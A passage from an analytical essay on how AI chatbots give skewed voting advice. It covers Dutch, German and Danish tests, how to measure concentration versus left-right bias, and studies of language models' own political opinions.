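The AP attributes the shortcomings to the way chatbots work and, according to The Jakarta Post, does not consider the bias deliberate. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment was not designed to establish either. The AP varied only the voter's views. To find a cause, it would also have needed to vary the chatbot or the information it received, for example by supplying every party's positions along with the voter's profile. If the recommendations then spread across more parties, the problem would be that the chatbots had lacked knowledge of the parties, and if they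 stayed concentrated, it would be how the chatbots used that knowledge.

When a profile copies the CDA's answers exactly, every distance formula ranks the CDA first, so a reasonable difference over formulas can hardly explain why the chatbots chose another party. They may have misjudged the CDA's positions, given familiar party names more weight than the voter's views, or matched by direction instead of closeness, but the test doesn't show which.

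The rest of the profiles need more caution. The AP used at least 100 per party, so it must have repeated or varied them. A varied profile may end up closer to a similar party than to the one it started from, in which case recommending the similar party could be good advice. This could explain some confusion between parties like the PVV and JA21, but random variation would move profiles from the PVV towards JA21 as well as the other way round, so it would not explain why the chatbots' recommendations keep going to the same two parties overall.

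The comparison with VAAs is also less informative than it sounds. The AP concludes that chatbots do not function neutrally compared with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, but it built the profiles from the statements in those VAAs, so StemWijzer could not have failed on a profile that copied a party's StemWijzer answers. A more demanding comparison would give the same profiles to people who follow Dutch politics. They would make mistakes too, since few people know 15 parties' positions on 30 issues, but they would surely name the CDA sometimes. Their results would show how much of the error comes from the difficulty of the task and how much is peculiar to chatbots.

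All four companies have also released new models since October 2025, so the percentages describe versions of the chatbots that voters no longer use.

### From test profiles to real voters

No voters took part in the test. The AP's profiles reflected positions on a whole set of statements, whereas a real user might type two sentences about housing and asylum. Users might also mix the views of several parties, mention a politician they dislike, or ask a follow-up question that changes the answer. The test therefore gives no estimate of how many people received misleading advice or acted on it.

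Equal numbers per party create a further gap between the test and the electorate. Let $q_j$ be the share of users whose benchmark match is party $j$, and $r_{ij}$ the probability that the chatbot recommends party $i$ to such a user. Party $i$'s share of all recommendations is then

$$S_i = \sum_j q_j\, r_{ij}$$

In the AP's test, every $q_j$ was one fifteenth. Among real users, $q_j$ is much larger for some parties than for others, so the same mistake can have very different effects depending on which party it involves.

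If a chatbot's only fault were sending every CDA profile to the PVV, the PVV's share in the test would double from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. If users matched parties in proportion to the 2025 vote, it would rise from about 17 percent to more than 28 percent, because the CDA won about 12 percent. If the chatbot sent the SGP's profiles to the PVV instead, the PVV's share in the test would again rise to 13.3 percent, but among these users it would rise by only about 2 points. Using equal numbers of profiles for each party is a good way to find which parties a chatbot overlooks. To estimate the effect on an election, a researcher would also need a realistic mix of users and the full table of which parties the chatbot recommended to each party's profiles.

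### Reactions and the municipal elections

The AP called on providers to keep their chatbots from giving voting advice, and argued that systems that do give it should start meeting the EU's rules for high-risk AI. According to the AP's 2026 report, providers had said earlier that they were taking measures against such advice, but these often did not work.

In February 2026 the MP Bikker asked the interior minister, Heerma, what had happened with the findings. Heerma replied in writing that the AP's report had helped prompt him to start talks with companies that offer language models (*Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026). He did not name the companies or report any response from them to the AP's figures.

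By then the AP had run another test, ahead of the municipal elections of 18 March 2026. Heerma was due to receive the results on a visit to the AP on 12 March, according to a memo by his civil servants, the Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026). Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email, reports in its blog post *The Blind Spot in the Booth* that the AP tested five chatbots this time, adding Claude, and that fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a local party. The post is a weak source, and its figure needs checking against the AP's own publication.

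If the figure is right, the omission is larger than anything in the first test. Dutch local parties each operate in only one or a few municipalities, but together they won about a third of the vote in the 2022 municipal elections. Beeble blames a lack of training text and says that the chatbots fell back on national parties such as the VVD, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. That would fit an explanation based on salience, since a party that runs only in Gouda rarely appears in national news and never in foreign news. The chatbots may also simply not have known where the voter lived, which they would need to know to recommend a local party. The result therefore depends on whether the profiles included a municipality and whether the chatbots could look up which parties were standing there.

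## How concentration differs from left–right bias, and how to measure both

The Dutch chatbots' two favourite parties largely offset each other on the left–right scale, so an average left–right position would hide most of the problem. Researchers need to measure concentration and left–right bias separately, because a chatbot can recommend only a few parties without leaning to either side overall, or lean to one side while recommending almost every party.

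### Three measures

Each measure uses two facts about every voter, the party they matched under the benchmark and the party the adviser recommended. As in the formula for the Dutch test, $q_j$ is party $j$'s share of the benchmark matches, $r_{ij}$ is the probability that the adviser recommends party $i$ to a voter matched with party $j$, and $S_i$ is party $i$'s share of all recommendations.

The mean left–right shift compares two averages. Every party has a position $x_i$ on a line from left to right, and the shift is the average position of the recommended parties minus the average position of the benchmark matches:

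$$\Delta = \sum_i x_i S_i - \sum_j x_j q_j$$

If low numbers are on the left, a negative result means that the advice moves voters to the left on average.

The effective number of parties measures how widely the recommendations spread:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i S_i^2}$$

If an adviser divides its recommendations equally among five parties, each share is 0.2, the squared shares add up to 0.2, and $N$ is 5. If one party gets 90 percent and the other four get 2.5 percent each, $N$ falls to 1.2. Political scientists use the same formula for parliaments, where a party with one seat should count less than a party with a hundred. An adviser is concentrated if its $N$ is lower than that of the benchmark matches.

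The hit rate of party $j$ is $r_{jj}$, the share of that party's own profiles for which the adviser names that party. Comparing hit rates across parties shows whose voters the adviser least often matches to their own party. The average of the hit rates, weighted by $q_j$, is the adviser's overall accuracy.

### Ten parties and three advisers

Suppose ten parties stand at positions 1 to 10, and each matches a tenth of the voters. A perfect adviser has a mean position of 5.5, an effective number of 10 and a hit rate of 100 percent for every party. The table compares it with three bad advisers.

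| Adviser | Rule | Mean position | Effective number | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Gives every voter the matching party | 5.5 | 10 | 100% |
| A | Sends voters of parties 1–5 to party 2 and voters of parties 6–10 to party 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 20% |
| B | Moves every voter one place to the left where possible | 4.6 | 8.3 | 10% |
| C | Swaps neighbours: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on | 5.5 | 10 | 0% |

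Adviser A recommends party 2 to half the voters and party 9 to the other half, so the mean is still 5.5 and there is no left–right shift, but it never recommends the other eight parties. Adviser B is biased to the left, with a shift of −0.9, but barely concentrates its advice. Party 1 keeps its own voters and gains those of party 2, for a total of 20 percent, while parties 2 to 9 get 10 percent each and party 10 gets none. The squared shares add up to 0.04 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.12, and one divided by 0.12 is about 8.3.

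A researcher who reported only the mean would call Adviser A unbiased. Reporting the effective number as well would reveal the problem with A but not the one with C, which passes both tests even though it never recommends the right party to a voter.

Hit rates can also mislead because they don't measure how far a wrong recommendation is from the right party. Adviser B gets fewer voters right than A does, but it never sends anyone more than one place away, while A sends the voters of party 5 to party 2. The average distance between the right party and the recommended one is 1.4 places for A and 0.9 for B. Where neighbouring parties are nearly alike, many voters might prefer B's mistakes.

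The mean shift also depends on who the users are. Suppose 60 percent of them belong on the right half of the line and 40 percent on the left, spread evenly within each half. The benchmark mean is then 6.0, but Adviser A's recommendations average 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, so the adviser seems to lean slightly to the right even though it treats both sides exactly as before. The shift measures only movement along the chosen line, so it doesn't change if an adviser replaces a Christian party with a secular one at the same point.

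### The Dutch figures

The upper limit of about six effective parties in the Dutch test comes from this formula. The 30 and 25 percent that Dutch News gives for the two favourites leave 45 percent for the other thirteen parties, or about 3.5 percent each if they share it equally:

$$N = \frac{1}{0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 13 \times 0.0346^2} = \frac{1}{0.168} \approx 6$$

An equal division minimizes the sum of squares, so $N$ can be at most six. If the four parties that almost never came first got nothing and the other nine shared the 45 percent equally, $N$ would be 5.7. It would fall further if one of those nine did much better than the rest, as the right-wing party JA21 may have. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write that the chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often for a young party with relatively little press coverage.

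These figures pool four chatbots, which hides how concentrated each one's advice is. If each of four chatbots recommended a different party, and always the same one to everybody, their pooled effective number of parties would be 4, although each chatbot's own number would be 1. The Dutch chatbot that put one of the two favourites first in more than 80 percent of cases had an effective number of at most about 3.

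Calculating the mean left–right shift would require every party's share and position. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens instead plotted how far the advice departed from the party profiles and how likely a profile was to end up at each place in the political landscape. These plots are more useful here than an average, because shifts of left-wing voters further left and right-wing voters further right would cancel each other out in an average.

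### Models' own political answers

In most research on political bias in language models, researchers give a model political statements and record whether it agrees, without involving a voter. For convenience, we can call the model's answers "opinions", whether or not they reflect anything like beliefs.

On questionnaires, these opinions lean left of centre fairly consistently. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, had a set of freely downloadable models answer the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 German election. They calculated each model's agreement with five parties in the Bundestag, shared out imaginary seats according to that agreement, and took the average position of the seats:

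$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i p_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is a party's number of imaginary seats, and $p_i$ is its place in the chamber, with Die Linke at −1, the SPD at −0.5, the Greens at 0, the CDU/CSU at 0.5 and the AfD at 1. All the models scored left of centre. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left end, the 32-billion-parameter class averaged 14 percent, and the largest models averaged 22 percent.

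Because $\theta$ is an average, it cannot show concentration. It would be zero if Die Linke and the AfD each had half the seats, and also if all five parties had a fifth each. The seating plan also puts the Greens exactly in the centre, to the right of the SPD, so a model that agreed more with the Greens and less with the SPD would seem to have moved right.

Editors choose the statements in a questionnaire, and a different selection might change the measured lean. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the persuasive preambles, leaving only the proposed action, and told each model to answer "for" or "against" (in the Spanish test it could also abstain). Then they compared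 the answers with the parties' recorded votes.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties. They agreed least with the PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. Rewording the prompt changed some answers, mostly those of the smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

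In a second analysis of the Dutch results, the models came out more centrist. Chen and colleagues took parties' positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties, and fitted a regression that predicts these positions from the parties' votes. They then applied it to the models' votes. The models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis, which is around the middle if the scale runs from 0 to 10. On the cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, near the CDA, DENK and the ChristenUnie, a smaller Christian party, while GroenLinks-PvdA and D66 scored about 1 to 2. The paper's general description of the models as liberal and progressive therefore fits Norway better than the Netherlands.

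The models in this study were small or old, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B. A tendency to answer "for" could also look like left-wing ideology. If left-wing opposition parties vote for more motions than governing parties do, a model with that tendency will agree with the left whatever the motions propose.

### The lean depends on the test

The Swiss vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and receive a government booklet about each one. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to a questionnaire with their answers to actual questions from these ballots.

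Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 elected members of the Swiss National Council, using the Smartvote questionnaire without its eight questions about dividing up a budget. The models clustered tightly on the centre-left, and their agreement with the parties generally declined from the Social Democrats and Greens on the left to the Swiss People's Party on the right. Neither a model's country of origin nor the availability of its weights predicted its position. Average agreement among the leading models from 19 families was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent among politicians from the same party. This similarity differs from concentrated advice because it concerns the models' own answers, and models with identical opinions could still recommend different parties to different voters.

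For the second test, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 ballot proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so it was left out of the comparison. The other eight no longer sided with the left. On Smartvote they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, but on the ballot proposals they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Five of the eight agreed with The Centre more than with any other party. A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right on the proposals, although a test with eight models could have detected only a very strong relationship.

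Barmettler calls Smartvote abstract and the ballot proposals concrete. The contrast is slightly overstated, since one Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. But the study suggests a good reason for the models' shift between the two. Left-wing parties support proposals for change more often than other parties do, so a model that becomes more reluctant to approve change will move away from them even if its ideology stays the same. Grok approved only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones. When a model rejects nearly every proposal, its agreement with a party mostly reflects how often that party recommends a no.

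Another problem is that the models may be remembering the results of past votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer as the electorate on 47 of the 48 proposals, and its training text probably included the results of many of them. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the electorate for votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes. Barmettler also argues that remembering results could not explain why the models moved towards the centre. It might explain some of the shift, because a centrist party tends to be on the winning side, so a model that repeats the results will often agree with that party.

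The language of the question can change a model's apparent politics. When asked in German, Mistral's model said yes to 17 percent of the proposals. In Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four national languages, it said yes to 82 percent of those it answered. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 47 of the 48 proposals.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

People rarely ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a statement, and are more likely to ask it for a speech or a letter to the editor. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on such writing tasks before the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of text, in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, making 148,302 requests in total. Another language model rated each text on a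 scale from entirely in favour of the proposal to entirely against it. The researchers have not yet completed a check by human readers.

They also had the eight parliamentary parties' positions on 97 of the proposals, taken from three Swedish VAAs. They scored each model from −2 to 2 on each proposal by averaging the scores of the texts it wrote under neutral prompts, and then measured the average gap between the model's scores and each party's positions. The table gives the results for three of the six models.

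| Party, from left to right | Claude | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but only by a small margin. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's party, and ChatGPT was almost as close to the Centre Party. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. These gaps are too small to support Bruinsma and colleagues' suggestion that the texts converge on the position of the largest party, which in Sweden is the Social Democrats.

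The distance measure would also place a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts closest to the party with the mildest answers, whichever side that party took. Such a model would score 0 on every proposal, while the parties' positions are always −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its distance to a party would therefore be 1 where the party answered mildly and 2 where it answered strongly. This affects ChatGPT in particular, because it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its column probably reflects the strength of the parties' answers as much as their direction.

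There are signs here too that models tend to support whatever proposal they are given. When prompted neutrally, no model argued against any of the 107 proposals in more than half of its texts on that proposal. The five models other than Grok wrote on average in favour of both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which is hard to read as a consistent view. The prompts probably contributed, since the neutral version of one task asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

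Comparing the models with each other largely avoids this problem, because they all received the same prompts. Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It wrote in favour of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (1.22 on the scale), while the other five averaged almost exactly zero. It argued on balance against a third legal gender and almost always for repealing the existing act, so its texts on gender did lean in one political direction.

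### Why a centre-left model can recommend a far-right party

In an opinion test the model responds to a statement, while in an advice test it has to name the party that best fits a voter's views. It can do this without sharing those views, much as a Social Democratic canvasser can tell a man who wants closed borders that he sounds like an AfD voter. The canvasser might be wrong, since the man could be closer to the CDU, but the mistake would not come from sympathy with the AfD.

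Training text can produce the same separation between the positions a model takes and the parties it names. An article that condemns the AfD's immigration policy still puts the party's name next to the policy. A model trained on many such articles may disagree with the statement that Germany should take fewer immigrants, yet name the AfD as soon as a voter agrees with it.

If a model's opinions did influence its advice, the errors should lean towards the model's own position. Suppose a model's own answers put it at position 4 among the ten parties in the example. If it simply recommended the party it agreed with, every voter would get party 4. If it moved each voter halfway towards its own position, a voter at 10 would get party 7 and a voter at 8 would get party 6. Either way, voters on the right would be sent to parties too far to their left.

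The Dutch chatbots instead sent most right-wing conservative profiles to the PVV. Their advice looks almost opposite to the answers that Chen and colleagues collected. The PVV was among the parties whose positions least matched the models' answers, but it came first in the advice most often. The CDA and DENK were close to the models on the cultural axis but almost never came first.

The German evidence is similar. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 voters on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and told it how important each issue was to them. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the voters. A matching rule based on issue-weighted city-block distance and experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 19 percent. The model recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to 2 percent of the voters, compared with 5 percent under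 the matching rule.

Both of those differences push the average to the right, whereas centre-left opinions influencing the advice would push it to the left. They also distinguish the German result from Adviser A's, because an adviser that moved voters away from the centre on both sides would have recommended Die Linke too often, as well as the AfD. Gemini's advice therefore seems to combine some concentration with a shift to the right.

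A weakness of this comparison is that the opinions and the advice come from different models. None of these studies tested Gemini 3 Flash's opinions. The most closely related model with usable results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was nearest to the Social Democrats in the Swedish study, though by an insignificant margin. It is possible, though not very likely, that Gemini 3 Flash has right-wing opinions.

A party's name can directly affect a model's answers. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the models the same motions but attributed each one to every party in turn. They measured how much each model's support changed compared with the version without a name. For most models, support fell when a motion was attributed to a party on the right, such as the VVD, the SGP or the PVV. GPT-4o mini showed this reaction strongly in all three countries.

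Chatbots may avoid recommending the PVV to some extent, as that evidence would suggest, in which case its share would have been above 30 percent without the aversion. But the motion test measures the model's own support, whereas a voter seeking advice wants to know which party she should support. A model that is reluctant to endorse the PVV could still identify it just as confidently as the right party for a voter with strict views on asylum.

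A model's own opinions could influence its recommendation more when a voter gives few or no policy views, because the model has less to match with party positions. They could also have more influence when a voter asks which side of an argument is right, adopts the answer, and then asks for a party. The voter's stated views then include some of the model's opinions, so even a perfect matching rule would reflect them in the recommendation.

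Researchers could test whether models' opinions affect their voting advice by giving the same models a questionnaire and then, in separate conversations, an equal number of voter profiles for each party. If they do, the models with the most left-wing answers should also shift voters furthest to the left. If the shifts are unrelated to the answers, the models' opinions are probably not the cause.

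## Why advice lands on the wrong party within the right bloc

Coarse placement could explain the Dutch vacuum cleaner effect without involving the model's own opinions. The model would place the voter only roughly, for example as "right-wing and conservative", and then name the party that best represents that part of the spectrum.

Training text would make this more likely. Journalists write about "right-wing voters" or "progressives" and illustrate each side with the party their readers know best. They rarely describe voters by their answers to 30 policy questions. A model trained on such text may connect the hypothetical SGP voter's wish for fewer asylum seekers with "right-wing voters" and the best-known party on the right.

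With coarse placement, most errors should consist of recommending the bloc's representative to voters who match another party in the bloc, while voters who match the representative should get correct advice. A model that confused similar parties would also make errors within the bloc, but it would recommend JA21 to PVV voters about as often as it recommended PVV to JA21 voters.

### How a single answer magnifies a small advantage

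When a chatbot names only one party to each voter, a slight preference for a party can give it a large share of the recommendations. Suppose a chatbot scores two parties in the same bloc from 0 to 100 on their agreement with a voter, and the more prominent party gets 5 extra points because its name comes up more easily. Five voters all agree more with the smaller party, by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. The chatbot recommends the prominent party to the first three and the smaller party to the other two, so the 5-point error changes the advice for 60 percent of the voters.

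If the chatbot printed both scores, the same error would do much less harm. Each of the five would see the smaller party at most 4 points behind and could treat the result as close. StemWijzer offers a "shootout" of extra statements for such cases.

A small advantage also misdirects more voters in a crowded bloc, where the parties are more alike. If the two parties were twice as alike, the voters' margins would shrink to 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the same bonus would change the advice for all five.

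But a small bonus cannot explain the Dutch result by itself. When a voter profile copies the SGP's answers exactly, the SGP agrees with it on every statement. If the PVV answered 12 of 30 statements differently, it would agree on only 60 percent, and a 5-point bonus would be far too small to close the 40-point gap. Suppose instead that the model places the voter mostly by a few headline issues, such as asylum and crime, on which the two parties agree. The parties then tie on those issues, and any bonus decides which one the model recommends. Placing voters this coarsely creates near-ties, and because the model names only one party, the party with the bonus wins all of them.

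The way a program picks words can add to this. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, give the formula for the probability of each possible next piece of text, where $s_i$ is the model's score for option $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/t}}$$

The temperature $t$ is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose the program is choosing between two party names, and the model scores the prominent one higher by 1. With those scores unchanged, the program picks the prominent party 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero.

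### An early experiment with city projects

Joshua Yang and colleagues at ETH Zurich took an early look at this kind of concentration. Yang told Swissinfo, in *AI would vote for mainstream parties, shows Swiss experiment*, that chatbots evaded questions about candidates, so the team asked about local projects that seemed non-political. Earlier, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs, choosing from 24 projects in Zurich. The researchers gave the same ballot to 180 simulated voters run on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 run on Llama 2.

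The models behaved more uniformly than the students. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, students approved from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly picked about five. GPT-4 Turbo also strongly favoured transport, especially cycling projects. At low temperatures, both models kept choosing similar sets of projects.

Raising the temperature made GPT-4 Turbo's votes more varied. Yang and colleagues measured the difference between two votes as one minus the number of shared projects divided by the number of distinct projects across both lists. The average difference was 0.44 at a temperature of 1 and 0.67 at 1.5. With five projects per list, two typical votes shared three or four projects at the lower temperature and two or three at the higher one. The votes became about as varied as the students', but more random and less accurate. Likewise, extra randomness in a chatbot's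 voting advice can spread recommendations over more parties without sending more voters to the right one.

In a second result on coarse placement, GPT-4 Turbo's votes moved closer to a student's when the researchers added a short description of that student's home district and favourite type of project. But the model relied too heavily on the description, at the expense of whatever else might have guided the choice. Real students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, while GPT-4 Turbo gave more.

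The experiment had no parties, and both models are now old, so Swissinfo's claim that an AI would "probably back an established party" goes well beyond the findings. The difficulty of spotting the problem in any one answer does carry over to voting advice. Each simulated voter gave a convincing reason for its choices, yet reversing the order of the projects changed the overall ranking. The researchers could see this effect only by adding up the votes.

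### Six thousand German voters

Atkinson and Saproza, two political scientists in Rome, published a larger test in November 2026, this time using parties and the views of real voters. They took the 6,022 respondents who had voted from a survey conducted after the 2025 German federal election. Each respondent had given a position from 1 to 11 on the three issues (taxes, immigration and climate) and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5.

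The researchers uploaded the answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 respondents. They told it to fill in a column with the party each person should vote for, writing "only one political party name, and nothing else", which ruled out a runner-up or an explanation.

The city-block benchmark covered seven parties, with positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Gemini named the party that the benchmark matched to the voter for just under 70 percent of voters. In just over half of all cases, it chose a party closer to the voter on the three issues than the one they had actually voted for. Gemini did far better on these measures than the Dutch chatbots.

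The mistakes were uneven across parties, though. The AfD received 29 percent of recommendations, well above its benchmark share of about 19 percent (20 in another passage of the paper) and almost twice the share of voters who said they had voted for it, just under 15 percent. Die Linke received under 2 percent, against a benchmark of 5, and Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party founded in 2024 that combines left-wing economics with strict immigration policy. The shares of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens were close to the benchmark.

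Only 32 percent of all recommendations differed from the benchmark, so a net gain of about 10 points for the AfD means that at least three in ten of those differences moved voters to the AfD. The advice also barely reduced agreement on the issues for people who had voted for the AfD, while it reduced agreement most for those who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW. Both findings fit the one-way errors expected from coarse placement.

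Most of the moves stayed within a bloc. The AfD's extra voters came overwhelmingly from the CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP, and most voters who matched Die Linke went to the SPD. A sizeable part of the BSW's voters went to the AfD, but the BSW doesn't clearly belong to either bloc. The main exception was a significant flow from the SPD, in the left bloc, to the CDU/CSU, in the right.

These flows show where the rightward shift in Gemini's advice came from. Die Linke lost voters to the more moderate SPD, the SPD lost some to the CDU/CSU, and the CDU/CSU lost some to the AfD. This looks more like a mirror image of Adviser B in the ten-party example, which moved voters one place to the left, than like two poles absorbing their blocs.

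The AfD's excess is also much smaller than the PVV's. Gemini recommended the AfD one and a half times as often as the benchmark did, while the Dutch chatbots recommended the PVV four and a half times as often as its share of profiles warranted. Part of the difference arises because the benchmark already recommended the AfD 19 percent of the time, so even recommending it to everyone would exceed the benchmark only about fivefold, compared with fifteenfold for the PVV. Germany also has fewer parties in each bloc, and Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models in the Dutch test.

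### Which causes fit the German pattern

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes, and the flows between parties help to tell them apart. The AfD may appear more often in training text because journalists and academics have written so much about it. Greater fame would explain its gains from the FDP and the BSW, as well as the SPD's gains from Die Linke. It explains the AfD's gains from the CDU/CSU less well, since the CDU/CSU is Germany's largest party and is also well known. To explain those gains, the AfD would need to be better known in a narrower sense, as the party that writers mention whenever they discuss immigration.

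Atkinson and Saproza liken their result to an earlier finding by von der Heyde and colleagues that language models underestimate support for smaller parties, but the parallel is weak. By Atkinson and Saproza's own account, the earlier study found that ChatGPT overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke in the 2017 election, when each won about 9 percent. That study also asked ChatGPT to predict people's votes rather than advise them on how to vote.

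Another possible explanation is that Gemini places the parties differently from the experts, for example by rating the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration. This kind of error could explain shifts between other parties as well as the AfD's gains. If Gemini placed most parties somewhat too far to the left, some of Die Linke's voters would seem to fit the SPD, some of the SPD's the CDU/CSU, and some of the CDU/CSU's the AfD. Three of the reported flows match this pattern.

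A directional rule, which favours parties that take strong positions on the voter's side, would also help the AfD. Discounting, in which voters expect a party to achieve only part of what it promises, would help it as well. Suppose immigration policy stands at 6 and a voter wants 8. If each party gets halfway to its goal, one that promises 8 will deliver 7 and one that promises 10 will deliver 8, so the voter picks the more extreme party. But both rules also favour more extreme parties on the left, so Die Linke should have gained too. They might contribute on the right, but they do not explain the whole pattern.

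Gemini may also have given immigration more weight than the voters did. For example, a voter might be at 11 on immigration and 6 on climate, and rate both as equally important. A party at 8 and 7 is 3 + 1 = 4 points away, and a party at 11 and 11 is 0 + 5 = 5 points away, so the first party is closer. If immigration counts double, the distances become 7 and 5, and the second party is closer. This would explain why voters who matched the BSW, which combines left-wing economics with a strict immigration policy, were advised to vote for the AfD. It would not explain a shift from Die Linke to the SPD.

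No single cause easily explains all the flows, although misplaced parties and unequal fame come closest. Some respondents may have hidden a vote for the AfD, but that would affect only the comparison with reported votes, not the gap between Gemini and the benchmark. Atkinson and Saproza also reject this explanation.

### How far to trust the German figures

Atkinson and Saproza ran all 6,022 voters through Gemini a second time, and the parties' shares were almost the same, so chance does not explain the AfD's surplus. About one in seven voters got a different party the second time, but these changes cancelled out across the sample, which suggests that many of them were close calls.

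Repeating the same procedure cannot reveal problems in the procedure, however. Handling 20 people at once saved time, but it made the parties Gemini wrote in the first rows part of the input for the later ones. If a party's name is more likely to come up after appearing several times, this format could add to the concentration. The prompt was also in English and gave views as numbers on an 11-point scale, whereas most German voters would write in German and describe their views in words. Running a few hundred of the same voters one at a time, in German, would show how much any of this matters.

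The benchmark also covers only three issues. It leaves out voters' views on Ukraine, pensions and abortion, so several parties can be almost equally close to a voter. Some of the 32 percent may therefore be defensible second choices. Near-ties alone should not favour one party so consistently, but an error in where the benchmark places a party could.

Two details in the write-up are also unclear. Atkinson and Saproza state that Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but their description of the data files includes the party each person had voted for. Gemini named that party in just over a third of cases, so it cannot have relied much on that information. The tax scale also runs in opposite directions in the paper's list of survey questions and in the prompt. The researchers reversed the scale at some point, and if they did so only after uploading the files, Gemini read every voter's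 economic views backwards. That is unlikely, given how often Gemini agreed with the benchmark. The error would also have made low-tax opponents of immigration look like ideal BSW voters, and Gemini almost never recommended the BSW.

### Denmark: a small party at the pole and another in the centre

If size determined which party chatbots recommend within a bloc, they would favour large parties in Denmark too. Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in February and March 2026. They built fictional voters from real candidates' answers to Altinget's Kandidattest and asked the models to recommend parties for these voters, using what the models had learned in training.

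According to the University of Copenhagen, the models recommended three parties disproportionately often, and some models never put three other parties first. The table compares the votes these two groups of parties received in the 2022 election.

| Party | Position | Vote in 2022 | First recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–Green Alliance | Left end | 5.1% | Disproportionately many |
| Moderates | Centre | 9.3% | Disproportionately many |
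| Liberal Alliance | Free-market right | 7.9% | Disproportionately many |
| Venstre | Centre-right | 13.3% | None from some models |
| Denmark Democrats | Right, strict on immigration | 8.1% | None from some models |
| Conservative People's Party | Centre-right | 5.5% | None from some models |

The neglected parties were slightly larger on average than the favoured ones. Venstre was the second-largest party in the country and had supplied several prime ministers. The Social Democrats, by far the largest party with 27.5 percent, were not among the three favourites either.

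A preference for parties at the poles would explain the success of the Red–Green Alliance but not that of the Moderates. A broader version of coarse placement fits both. A model may divide the spectrum into more than two regions and pick the clearest representative of each, with the Red–Green Alliance for the left, the Moderates for the centre and Liberal Alliance for low taxes and a small state. Venstre and the Conservatives, which stand close together on the centre-right, would then both lose out.

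The case of the Denmark Democrats is harder to explain. Both they and the Moderates first entered parliament in 2022, with similar vote shares and well-known former Venstre ministers as leaders, so age and size cannot explain why the models treated them so differently. The Moderates' leader, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, is a former prime minister who became foreign minister, so English-language newspapers have written far more about him. But Venstre was in the same government, and the models rarely recommended it either.

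Some misdirected recommendations may be reasonable, because candidates do not always agree with their own party. A Venstre candidate with strong views on tax could be closer to Liberal Alliance. But a model that never puts Venstre first also gets the party's most typical candidates wrong. The size of the favourites' advantage is unclear, because "disproportionately often" could mean one and a half times as often, as for the AfD, or several times as often.

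The Danish study also helps show whether a model's own opinions drive its advice, because Brandl and her colleagues tested both the opinions and the advice. The models' own answers put them near the Social Democrats and Alternativet. Neither was among the three parties the models recommended too often, and Liberal Alliance is far from both.

### When the voter gives no side

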